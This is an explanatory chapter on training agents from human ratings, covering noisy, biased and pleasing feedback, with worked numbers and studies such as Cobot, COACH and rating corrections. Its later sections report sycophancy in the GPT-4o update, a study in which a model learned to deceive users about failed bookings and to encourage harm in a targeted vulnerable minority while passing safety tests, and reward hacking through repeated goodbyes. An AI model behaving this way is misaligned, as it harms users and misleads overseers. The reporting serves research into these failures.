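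If three people in the room like jokes, two dislike them and each votes accordingly, the agent jokes 60 per cent of the time. The average reward per person is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 from joking every time. Voting lowers the total reward but lets the minority sometimes get its way. An agent that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards can end up serving one person and never the other. Shelton shows this with a small simulated maze in which two users reward different routes. He tested the voting method only in simulations of this kind.

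### What Cobot learned, and from whom

Most people tried training Cobot briefly and stopped. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. The researchers report the clearest results for two of the most active trainers, whom they call User M and User S.

| | User M | User S |
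|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment events | 594 | 69 |
| Preferred actions | roll calls | comments on the room |
| Probability if Cobot chose at random | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Probability in the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 |

When either user entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences, and shifted back when they left. The ranking of actions in each user's learned policy also closely matched the ranking of the rewards that user had given.

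A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated one. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there, showing different preferences than in the Living Room. Cobot could learn such differences because its state recorded the current room and whether it had used a roll call before.

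Learning a separate policy for each person takes a lot of data. If ratings are +1 or −1, it takes about 25 of them to estimate an action's average reward with a standard error of at most 0.2. Nine actions therefore require 225 ratings, even if rewards don't depend on the situation. That is enough for one shared policy, but separate policies for 254 users would require 57,150 ratings. Cobot received about 12 rating events per user.

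Statisticians often compromise by starting from the group's average and moving towards the individual's as data accumulate. With $n$ ratings from a user, the estimate could be

$$\frac{n \times \text{user's average} + 10 \times \text{group average}}{n+10}$$

If the group's average for a joke is 0.2, the agent jokes with a new user. After two punishments of −1, the estimate falls to (−2 + 2)/12 = 0, the same as for a plain remark. After a third, the agent stops joking with this person. Cobot instead started all its weights at zero, so it could not use what others had taught it when it met a newcomer.

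Pooling ratings from different people is still common, and it makes sense when people seldom return. Song and colleagues' 2026 mall robot learned one set of preferences for everyone, so a visitor who needed slow speech usually got whatever suited the majority. Meta's 2025 model of heart reactions learned from users in general, which gives people who hand out many hearts more influence than those who give none. A personal assistant like the kind trained in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) avoids conflict between users if it serves a single owner, but then it can learn only from that owner's reactions.

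Users of current chatbots probably disagree with one another a good deal. Broukhim and colleagues found low agreement among raters of chatbot replies. Error or leniency caused some of the disagreement, but differences in taste probably caused some of it too.

### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, although a rising average is the usual sign that reinforcement learning is working. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a feature that amused them at first could later irritate them. And once Cobot behaved as someone wished, that person saw less need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot was learning what they liked.

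Cobot's average reward can fall even as its behaviour comes to suit a person much better. Suppose Cobot chooses someone's favourite action 30 per cent of the time, and the person rewards it one time in five. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If Cobot later chooses the action 90 per cent of the time, but the person rewards it only one time in twenty, the average falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

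The researchers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success and instead checked whether the policies matched the feedback. Because this comparison uses the same rewards that trained the policies, it shows that the algorithm learned from feedback, but not that people enjoyed Cobot's company more. For most users, the decline could equally reflect contentment, boredom or annoyance.

If tastes drift, old ratings mislead. A designer can give them less weight, for example by halving every rating's weight each month. The stored ratings then never count for more than two months' worth of new ones. For User S, who gave about 14 a month, that is the equivalent of 28 new ratings. Weighting by age therefore makes the shortage of data worse, especially for per-user learning. User O's irritation with repeated roll calls suggests that some apparent drift could be handled more easily by recording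 in the state how often the agent has recently done the same thing.

### Judging the agent against its own past

Feedback can also fade because people compare an action with what the agent usually does. Most studies of this kind of teaching used simulated animals or robots instead of dialogue. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers scored every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

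In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, it took the same tolerable route for every group, avoiding the green squares but wasting time. The table gives the scores for the first step of that round.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Tolerable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

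The same step earned praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the action's expected total reward, as in GP-Sarsa, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from following its policy. Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies, worth 2, 5 and 8 points. If the chatbot nearly always gives the worst reply, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = 3 and earns praise. Once the chatbot nearly always gives the best reply, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 − 8 = −3. The best reply's advantage is then close to zero, so praise for it fades even if the teacher is neither tired nor bored.

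The model only partly fits the dog experiment. A dog that repeated its tolerable behaviour had not changed, so its step should have scored about zero, but people gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged it partly against the shortest route, the behaviour they were trying to teach. They had also seen examples of all three behaviours beforehand, which may have encouraged them to compare them.

The group's algorithm, *Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* (COACH), updates the policy as REINFORCE does, but uses the teacher's score in place of the rating minus the baseline, because the teacher has in effect already subtracted the baseline. If the teacher says nothing, the score is zero and the policy doesn't change, so fading praise doesn't undo what the agent has learned.

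An algorithm that treats each score as a measurement of an action's fixed value can unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by training a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier method that predicts the teacher's score for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted score. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted score for staying.

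*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the teacher's feedback equals the advantage exactly. A real teacher has to estimate the agent's current policy by watching it. Regular users, like those in the Living Room, can do this, but someone who phones a restaurant guide once has no earlier behaviour to compare with. This may be one reason why the callers of 2011 became more lenient as the system improved, while the dog trainers became stricter.

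### Praise and silence

People teaching an agent tend to praise it more than they punish it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from praise, though they may also have given up on punishment because it didn't visibly react.

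Raters who score every reply too high by the same amount do little harm, because subtracting a baseline removes the excess. Praising poor replies is worse, because it narrows the gap in reward between good and bad ones, as the Cambridge callers' mistaken approvals did. An agent that adds up its rewards may also learn to make mistakes so that it can be rewarded for correcting them. If it loses 0.5 points for a mistake and gains 1 for the correction, it comes out half a point ahead each time it does both. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of cycle led to unintended behaviour.

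The robot's teachers also used rewards to indicate what it should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to make the robot pick it up, but the algorithm treated the reward as feedback on what had already happened. Their feedback also became more frequent during training, unlike that of Cobot's users. Thomaz and colleagues think people gave more once they saw that it helped. The participants also trained the robot for only one session, which gave them less opportunity to get bored, and their pay depended on the result, which gave them more reason to continue.

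Unlike teachers who prefer to give praise, the ChatGPT users in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* rarely praised a reply. They wanted an answer and were not trying to train anything, so they had little reason to comment on a good reply.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues found that some trainers stay silent when an action is right and others when it is wrong, so silence can mean different things from different people. Their algorithms treat feedback as evidence about what the trainer wants and take these habits into account.

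Suppose a reply is equally likely to be good or bad. One teacher praises 80 per cent of good replies and criticises 10 per cent of bad ones. This teacher is silent after 20 per cent of good replies and 90 per cent of bad ones, so after a silence the chance that the reply was good is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.9} = 0.18$$

Another teacher criticises 80 per cent of bad replies and praises 10 per cent of good ones. If good and bad replies are equally common, the chance that a reply was good after this teacher's silence is 0.82. An agent that counts every silence as a rating of zero misreads both teachers, and one that ignores silence loses information. Loftin and colleagues report that interpreting silence correctly can make learning significantly faster.

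The agent needs enough feedback from a person to learn their habits, which is hard to get from someone who calls only once. A caller to a restaurant guide who hangs up without rating the call may have got the phone number they wanted or lost patience with the system.

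## Correcting for unreliable ratings

Designers can discard doubtful ratings, adjust the reward for known error rates, collect ratings from more people, or look for suspicious ratings during training. Each remedy needs information that the caller's rating doesn't contain, such as the caller's task, a measurement of how often callers are wrong, or a second opinion that isn't prone to the same errors.

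### Keeping only ratings that match the task

In 2013, Gašić and colleagues used an agreement filter, which keeps a call only if the caller's rating matches the task check. This relies on two judgements with different weaknesses seldom being wrong about the same call. A caller may rate a call a success without noticing that the postcode is missing, and the check may mark a call as a failure because the caller forgot to request the postcode. In both cases the judgements differ, and the filter drops the call.

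During learning in 2011, callers approved 94 per cent of complete calls and 57 per cent of incomplete ones. At those rates, the filter keeps about 70 of every 100 calls. Similarly, Su and colleagues needed about 700 calls in 2016 to get 500 usable ones.

The filter makes real differences between replies easier to see. Suppose one reply completes 60 per cent of tasks and another completes 50 per cent. With every rating included, their approval rates differ by 3.7 points. Among the calls that the filter keeps, their success rates are 77 and 69 per cent, a difference of 8 points.

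But training can still favour the worse system, because the filter drops failed calls that callers approved instead of penalising the system for them. In the earlier example, an abrupt system completes 60 per cent of tasks and a fluent one completes 50 per cent. After filtering, the abrupt system's success rate is 62 per cent and the fluent system's is 69 per cent. Using the task check alone would rank them correctly, but it would also penalise the system whenever a caller forgot part of the task.

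The filter improved task completion in the 2011 offline test, but in 2016 callers approved fewer calls with the filtered policy than with one that learned from every rating. The difference was about two standard errors. These results are compatible, because removing undeserved approvals reduces how much the policy is rewarded for winning approval. The 2016 figures cover only the callers' verdicts, so they don't show which policy completed more tasks.

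The filter's main limit is that it requires knowing what the caller wanted, which nobody does outside an experiment. Su and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible for most real services. Their 2015 success predictor avoids this problem but needs a simulator.

### Adjusting the reward

If designers know how often callers are wrong, they can keep every call and change what each rating is worth. As before, $h$ and $f$ are the chances that a caller approves a complete and an incomplete call, and a policy that completes a share $p$ of its tasks gets an average rating of $f + (h-f)p$. Solving this for $p$ gives a correction for a single rating $r$:

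$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

With $h = 0.94$ and $f = 0.57$, a rating of 1 counts as about 1.16 and a rating of 0 as about −1.54. The average is then right for both kinds of call:

$$0.94 \times 1.16 + 0.06 \times (-1.54) \approx 1$$

$$0.57 \times 1.16 + 0.43 \times (-1.54) \approx 0$$

However, the correction makes individual rewards vary much more. For a policy that completes 60 per cent of its tasks, accurate ratings have a variance of 0.24, and corrected ratings have a variance of 1.20. The correction multiplies both the average difference between two replies and the random variation by 2.7. If the rating is the whole reward and the error rates are the same for every reply, it therefore doesn't change which reply looks better or how many calls are needed to tell.

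The correction is useful when the reward includes terms other than the rating. In the Cambridge formula, it restores the average value of a completed task from 7.4 points to the intended 20, so asking useful extra questions raises the average reward again. But a seven-turn call then receives 16 points if the caller approves and −38 if not, so a single wrong keypress changes the reward by 54 points instead of 20.

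*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* extends the method to scales with more than two levels. It puts the true reward levels in a list $R$ and multiplies them by the inverse of the confusion matrix $C$:

$$\hat R = C^{-1}R$$

For a five-point scale, the designer has to know all 20 independent error rates in the matrix. The paper proves that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the best policy if the matrix is right. For ratings of 1 and 0, its upper bound on the number of samples needed is proportional to $1/(h-f)^2$, which is about 7 at the callers' rates.

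The paper's experiments used video games and simple control tasks with artificial errors, not human raters. Across five Atari games, programs trained on corrected rewards scored on average 84.6 per cent higher than programs trained on faulty rewards at a 10 per cent error rate, and 80.8 per cent higher at a 30 per cent error rate. The programs using corrected rewards had to estimate the error rates themselves. The gains were uneven, and in one game at the 30 per cent rate the corrected version scored 262 points against 409 for the uncorrected one.

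In another task, a program earned a point for every step that it kept a pole upright, up to 200. Errors changed some of these rewards from +1 to −1. Under heavy noise, one algorithm scored 57 with the faulty rewards and 172 with corrected ones. If errors flip more than half of the rewards, the program loses points on average for keeping the pole up, so it does best by letting it fall quickly. Correcting the rewards makes keeping the pole up worthwhile again, much as it restores the value of an extra question on the telephone.

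### Error rates that change

To estimate the error rates, *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* collects several rewards for the same action in the same situation and treats the most common one as correct. This works only if an action has the same true reward every time, but the same reply can lead to a good call or a bad one. The method would also miss failures that the Cambridge callers didn't notice. They approved 57 per cent of incomplete calls, so the most common rating for such a call is 1, and the method would count it as a success.

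The designer therefore needs test calls with known outcomes. With 100 complete and 100 incomplete calls, the estimate of $h-f$ has a standard error of about 0.055. A bonus meant to be worth 20 points could then easily be off by three points.

The test callers also have to resemble the people who use the service. Su and colleagues suggest that real users might rate more consistently than paid testers. If real users approve 95 per cent of complete calls and only 20 per cent of incomplete ones, a correction based on the testers' error rates makes a completed task worth about 40 points instead of 20, and the system would ask too many questions.

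Even with the right callers, the rates change as the system improves. Suppose the Cambridge group had measured them only once, with the random policy, and obtained 0.80 and 0.26. The average rating of 76.9 per cent during learning would then imply that the system completed 94 per cent of its tasks, when it completed only 54 per cent. The simulator-trained policy's 85.7 per cent would imply a completion rate of 111 per cent.

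An impossible figure is easier to notice than a correction that rewards the wrong behaviour. If the system becomes more fluent without completing more tasks, callers overlook more failures and the corrected reward rises. Regular test calls can keep the average accurate, but a single pair of error rates cannot remove an advantage that some replies have over others.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) train language models with automatic answer checkers. They compare the correction above with one that reweights each update so that it points in the right direction on average. The second method needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and it was more stable under heavy noise. For the Cambridge callers, this rate would be the easier one to keep up to date, because they rejected 6 per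 cent of complete calls with both the learning policy and the simulator-trained one, while their approval of incomplete calls differed by 11 points. But when each turn carries a penalty, the right direction may not be enough, because the size of the success reward also matters.

### A computer-use agent with an unreliable judge

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the correction to an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the task description and the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. They then trained the agent on the judge's verdicts, with and without the correction. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent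 completed.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model for all three, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model for all three, corrected | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate models, corrected | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Most of the improvement on macOS and Linux did not require any correction. The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average with separate models and 1.6 with a single model.

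It is not obvious why the correction helped. The final verdict was the only reward, so with fixed error rates the correction just rescales it. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such rescaling doesn't affect this type of algorithm on average, although it can affect how stable training is. If the benefit came from evening out the judge's different error rates on the three operating systems, it should have been largest for the single model, but it was smallest there. All six comparisons favour the correction, but three of them involve the same pair of models, and Sumyk and Kosovan give no margins of error for the success rates. The result is encouraging for the method, but it is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

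Like a caller, the judge gives one verdict at the end and can't see whether anything went wrong inside the system. But developers can run it on thousands of tasks with known outcomes, as often as they like, and boredom doesn't change its standards. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that its error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches unfamiliar screens. They suggest measuring the rates separately for different types of task, and limiting extreme rewards when the judge is only slightly better than chance.

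### Asking several raters

Su and colleagues describe multiple ratings of the same conversation as an effective way to reduce the effect of raters' mistakes. Suppose each rater is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The majority of three is wrong with probability

$$e^3 + 3e^2(1-e)$$

If three raters each make independent errors 10 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. If each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 22 per cent of the time with three raters and 16 per cent with five.

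Voting works this way only if each rater is right more than half the time. The Cambridge callers were usually wrong about incomplete calls, so a majority vote among similar raters would be wrong even more often. The table shows what would happen if three people with the callers' error rates judged every call. The last column is for the case where 40 per cent of incomplete calls look faultless to everyone and raters make independent mistakes about the rest.

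| Call counts as a success if | Complete calls counted | Incomplete calls counted, independent mistakes | Incomplete calls counted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rater approves | 94% | 57% | 57% |
| at least two of three approve | 99% | 60% | 52% |
| all three approve | 83% | 19% | 41% |

If raters make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three raters hardly improves on a single rating. The difference in approval rates between complete and incomplete calls rises only from 37 to 39 percentage points, and larger panels reduce it. With 101 raters, a majority would approve practically all complete calls and 92 per cent of incomplete ones. Requiring all three raters to approve instead increases the difference to 65 points.

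Most of that gain disappears if the raters all overlook the same failures. No voting rule can detect these, so even unanimous approval gives a difference of only 42 points. Standardising each rater's scores doesn't help either, because it removes differences between raters but not the mistakes they share.

Raters seem likely to share blind spots. For example, the Amazon panel's satisfaction ratings hardly predicted whether the customer's task had succeeded. If an agent confirms a refund, giving one extra rater access to the refund records would help more than asking ten more people to read the same transcript. The agreement filter works on this principle, since its task check uses information that the caller may have forgotten.

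### Finding suspect ratings during training

The noise term in the Cambridge reward model gives ratings less weight when similar calls receive inconsistent ones. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) instead try to identify individual wrong ratings and reverse them while the agent learns. Their method builds on COACH, which treats a teacher's score as the advantage of an action.

A separate model, the classifier, predicts whether the teacher should approve of an action in a given situation. It starts with a small set of correct ratings. When a new rating arrives, the algorithm scores how surprising it is by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave it. If the classifier expects approval with a probability of 0.9, an approval scores 0.1 and a rejection scores 2.3.

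If the designer believes that 30 per cent of ratings are wrong, the algorithm keeps the 70 per cent with the lowest scores. It also reverses some of the most surprising ratings, on the reasoning that a wrong yes should have been a no. The agent and the classifier both learn from the corrected ratings.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. The teacher was a program that could already do the task. It approved the best action and rejected all others, and the researchers reversed a random 30 or 40 per cent of its ratings. They ran every experiment ten times.

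With 30 per cent of ratings wrong, the method learned all three tasks and outperformed COACH without a filter. With 40 per cent wrong, it still outperformed COACH, but its performance at balancing the pole was unstable, and it fell short of the 200 points that count as a successful landing. The paper's claim that agents learn successfully when up to 40 per cent of feedback is wrong therefore doesn't hold for its hardest task.

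Unfiltered COACH could also learn to balance the pole with 40 per cent of ratings wrong, but only slowly and with unlimited feedback. When the researchers limited it to 1,000 ratings, its performance deteriorated and it eventually lost what it had learned. So the filter helps most when ratings are limited, as they usually are in live training.

The classifier has to keep learning too. In the pole task, with 30 per cent of ratings wrong, the share of correct ratings among those the classifier kept rose to about 95 per cent when it continued learning. A classifier that stopped learning after the initial examples became less accurate, because the agent moved on to situations those examples didn't cover. With 40 per cent of ratings wrong, continued learning helped less, and accuracy fell and fluctuated.

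The full method needed only 20 to 25 initial examples for the pole task, 12 for the door and 150 for the spacecraft. Each contained the best action for a situation, which in dialogue would amount to a labelled example. When the starting set for the pole task contained errors, the method still worked with 10 or 20 per cent of ratings wrong, but performed worse at 30 per cent.

The experiments also assume that the designer knows the share of wrong ratings, that this share never changes, and that mistakes are equally likely after good and bad actions. The last two assumptions don't hold for the Cambridge callers, who approved most incomplete calls. A classifier trained on their ratings may therefore learn to predict approval after a call that is fluent but incomplete. It would then classify a rating from the rare caller who notices the missing postcode as wrong, and the algorithm could reverse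 a correct rating.

The method assumes that every action has one correct rating, so it would also treat sincere differences in taste as errors, such as a minority's dislike of a joke. Li and colleagues did not test the method with human teachers or with less regular errors, and they leave both to future work.

### Flipped verdicts in simulated conversations

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wrong feedback in conversations. Their group includes Milica Gašić, first author of the Cambridge trials of 2011 and 2013. Their system helps simulated users find hotels, restaurants, attractions and trains. It learns through changes to its prompt, the written instructions given to the language model, while the model's weights stay the same.

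In each round, the system holds ten conversations. A second language model, the critic, comments on them turn by turn. It predicts the user's next emotion and whether the conversation will succeed, and suggests improvements. Another model uses the comments to write two new versions of the prompt, and the system keeps the one with the higher score in validation conversations. When no errors were added, the success rate rose over eight rounds from 42 per cent to an average of 62 per cent across the five language models the researchers tried as critic and rewriter.

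The researchers then reversed 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the external verdicts on whether a conversation had succeeded. They repeated the training four times for each setting and tested each trained system on 100 conversations. Performance stayed close to the level reached without reversals when up to 40 per cent of verdicts were reversed, and declined at 60 per cent.

A decline at 60 per cent is unsurprising, because more than half of the verdicts are then reversed. The result at 40 per cent is more surprising, because random errors at that rate reduce the difference in average rating between two replies to a fifth of its true size, and ten conversations per round is very little data. Lin and colleagues explain that the critic's turn-by-turn comments don't depend on the reversed verdicts, so the system still had useful feedback.

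The critic also saw the simulated user's goal and the system's database calls, which most outside observers would not see, and the method worked less well when either was removed. If the researchers left the validation scores unaltered, these may also have protected the system, because a prompt based on bad advice would have lost to a better one. The experiment shows that a system can tolerate many wrong verdicts if it has a separate, reliable source of feedback, but not that it can learn from the verdicts alone.

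Of these tests of wrong feedback, this one is closest in form to live rating, since the system holds whole conversations and receives a verdict on each. The errors are its least realistic part, because the researchers reversed verdicts at random, whereas callers are most likely to be wrong when a failed call sounds successful. A critic on a public service could read the transcript of such a call, but without the caller's goal it might well make the same mistake.

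## Ratings that reward pleasing answers

The Cambridge callers approved incomplete calls because they had overlooked something. A language model can also get undeserved approval through its wording, because a rating records how someone felt about an answer at the time. People like accurate answers, but they also like praise, agreement and confident reassurance, and training on ratings reinforces all of these. Researchers call the resulting habit of telling people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

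Suppose users show a chatbot business plans that all have a serious flaw. A review that points out the flaw gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of them, and an enthusiastic review that ignores it gets one from 75 per cent. After 50 ratings of each kind of review, the honest kind would still have the higher approval rate by chance about one time in 20, but after 5,000 it practically never would. The error is systematic, so more ratings only make the agent more reliably sycophantic. Asking three users about each review and taking the majority makes the bias worse by widening the gap from 15 percentage points to 20.

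### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

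OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data.

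Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal scores an honest review of a business plan 0.10 higher than an enthusiastic one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.15 lower. If the thumbs signal makes up a third of the reward, the honest review scores about 0.02 higher overall. If it makes up half, the honest review scores about 0.03 lower, and training pushes the model toward the enthusiastic one.

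OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed, but the company doesn't report such a test.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. They included no test for sycophancy, and the other automated tests looked good. In a small A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't reveal that those ratings are a poor reward, since a sycophantic model does well on both the test and the reward.

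OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not announce that it would stop using thumbs ratings. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. It planned to add an early test phase for volunteers and to rely more on hands-on testing. But long-term satisfaction may be hard to use as a reward. Han and colleagues at Meta found that signals such as whether users come back can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than immediate reactions.

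### Misleading only the users who reward it

The GPT-4o update changed how the model treated users in general, so OpenAI noticed within days. A model that misleads only a few of its users is harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed with simulated users that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce such a model.

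The researchers began with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which also gave the ratings. The researchers then trained it on the conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns from individual replies marked good or bad and doesn't need comparisons between replies.

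| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | has a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | to encourage it |
| Booking | wants a flight or similar, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
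| Politics | asks about a political issue | to agree, however extreme the user's view |

At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, though it behaved badly in some of the advice conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

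In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the booking assistant, because no user could see that the tool had failed, but much less so in therapy, where many people would value difficult advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without that hint.

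A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose the vulnerable 2 per cent approve 90 per cent of harmful replies and 20 per cent of honest ones, while everyone else approves 5 per cent of harmful replies and 80 per cent of honest ones.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful to everyone | 6.7% |
| Honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful only to the vulnerable 2 per cent | 80.2% |

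The targeted policy earns the most reward. Treating vulnerable users differently is highly rewarded because it raises their approval from 20 to 90 per cent. Overall approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which a developer would probably mistake for an ordinary improvement. Cobot's separate policies for its users relied on the same ability to treat people differently, but for a harmless purpose.

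### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful habits by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This had little effect, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer while it went on encouraging vulnerable users. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language had already been poor at detecting the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

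The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A traveller would soon discover a false booking, but might never suspect that the advice about the weather was a way to hide an error.

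The researchers also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, although it had never been trained with such reasoning. A developer who checked the reasoning for signs of bad intent might therefore find it reassuring.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. The advice setting is particularly artificial, since users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot higher. The researchers also chose the 2 per cent figure, so it doesn't estimate how many people are vulnerable. Real users may give less obvious clues about themselves. The study shows that ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users if that group exists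 and the model can recognise it.

### More hearts, and more goodbyes

Training on user feedback can also make a deployed assistant more popular, though few studies have tested this with the public. The improvement in the shopping agent trained on JD.com purchases, for example, was measured only on stored logs, but Han and colleagues measured their 28 per cent rise in hearts among live users of Meta's chatbot.

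They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to return. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. Someone who enjoys the chatbot is likely both to give hearts and to return, so these correlations don't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

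The reward model's predictions were useful for comparing versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in hearts was 0.95. But the researchers had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and when they began to do so, side effects appeared. The table compares a version trained with no weight on hearts to two trained with some. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

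| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, relative to no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28 per cent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain, 9.7 per cent, is less certain than its reported significance ($p = 0.034$) suggests, because the calculation treats every reply as independent, but some users probably give many hearts and others none.

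The helpfulness score fell by 0.25, or 16 per cent, at the higher weight. The percentage means little because the score was learned from comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56 per cent of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing what the designers intended. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

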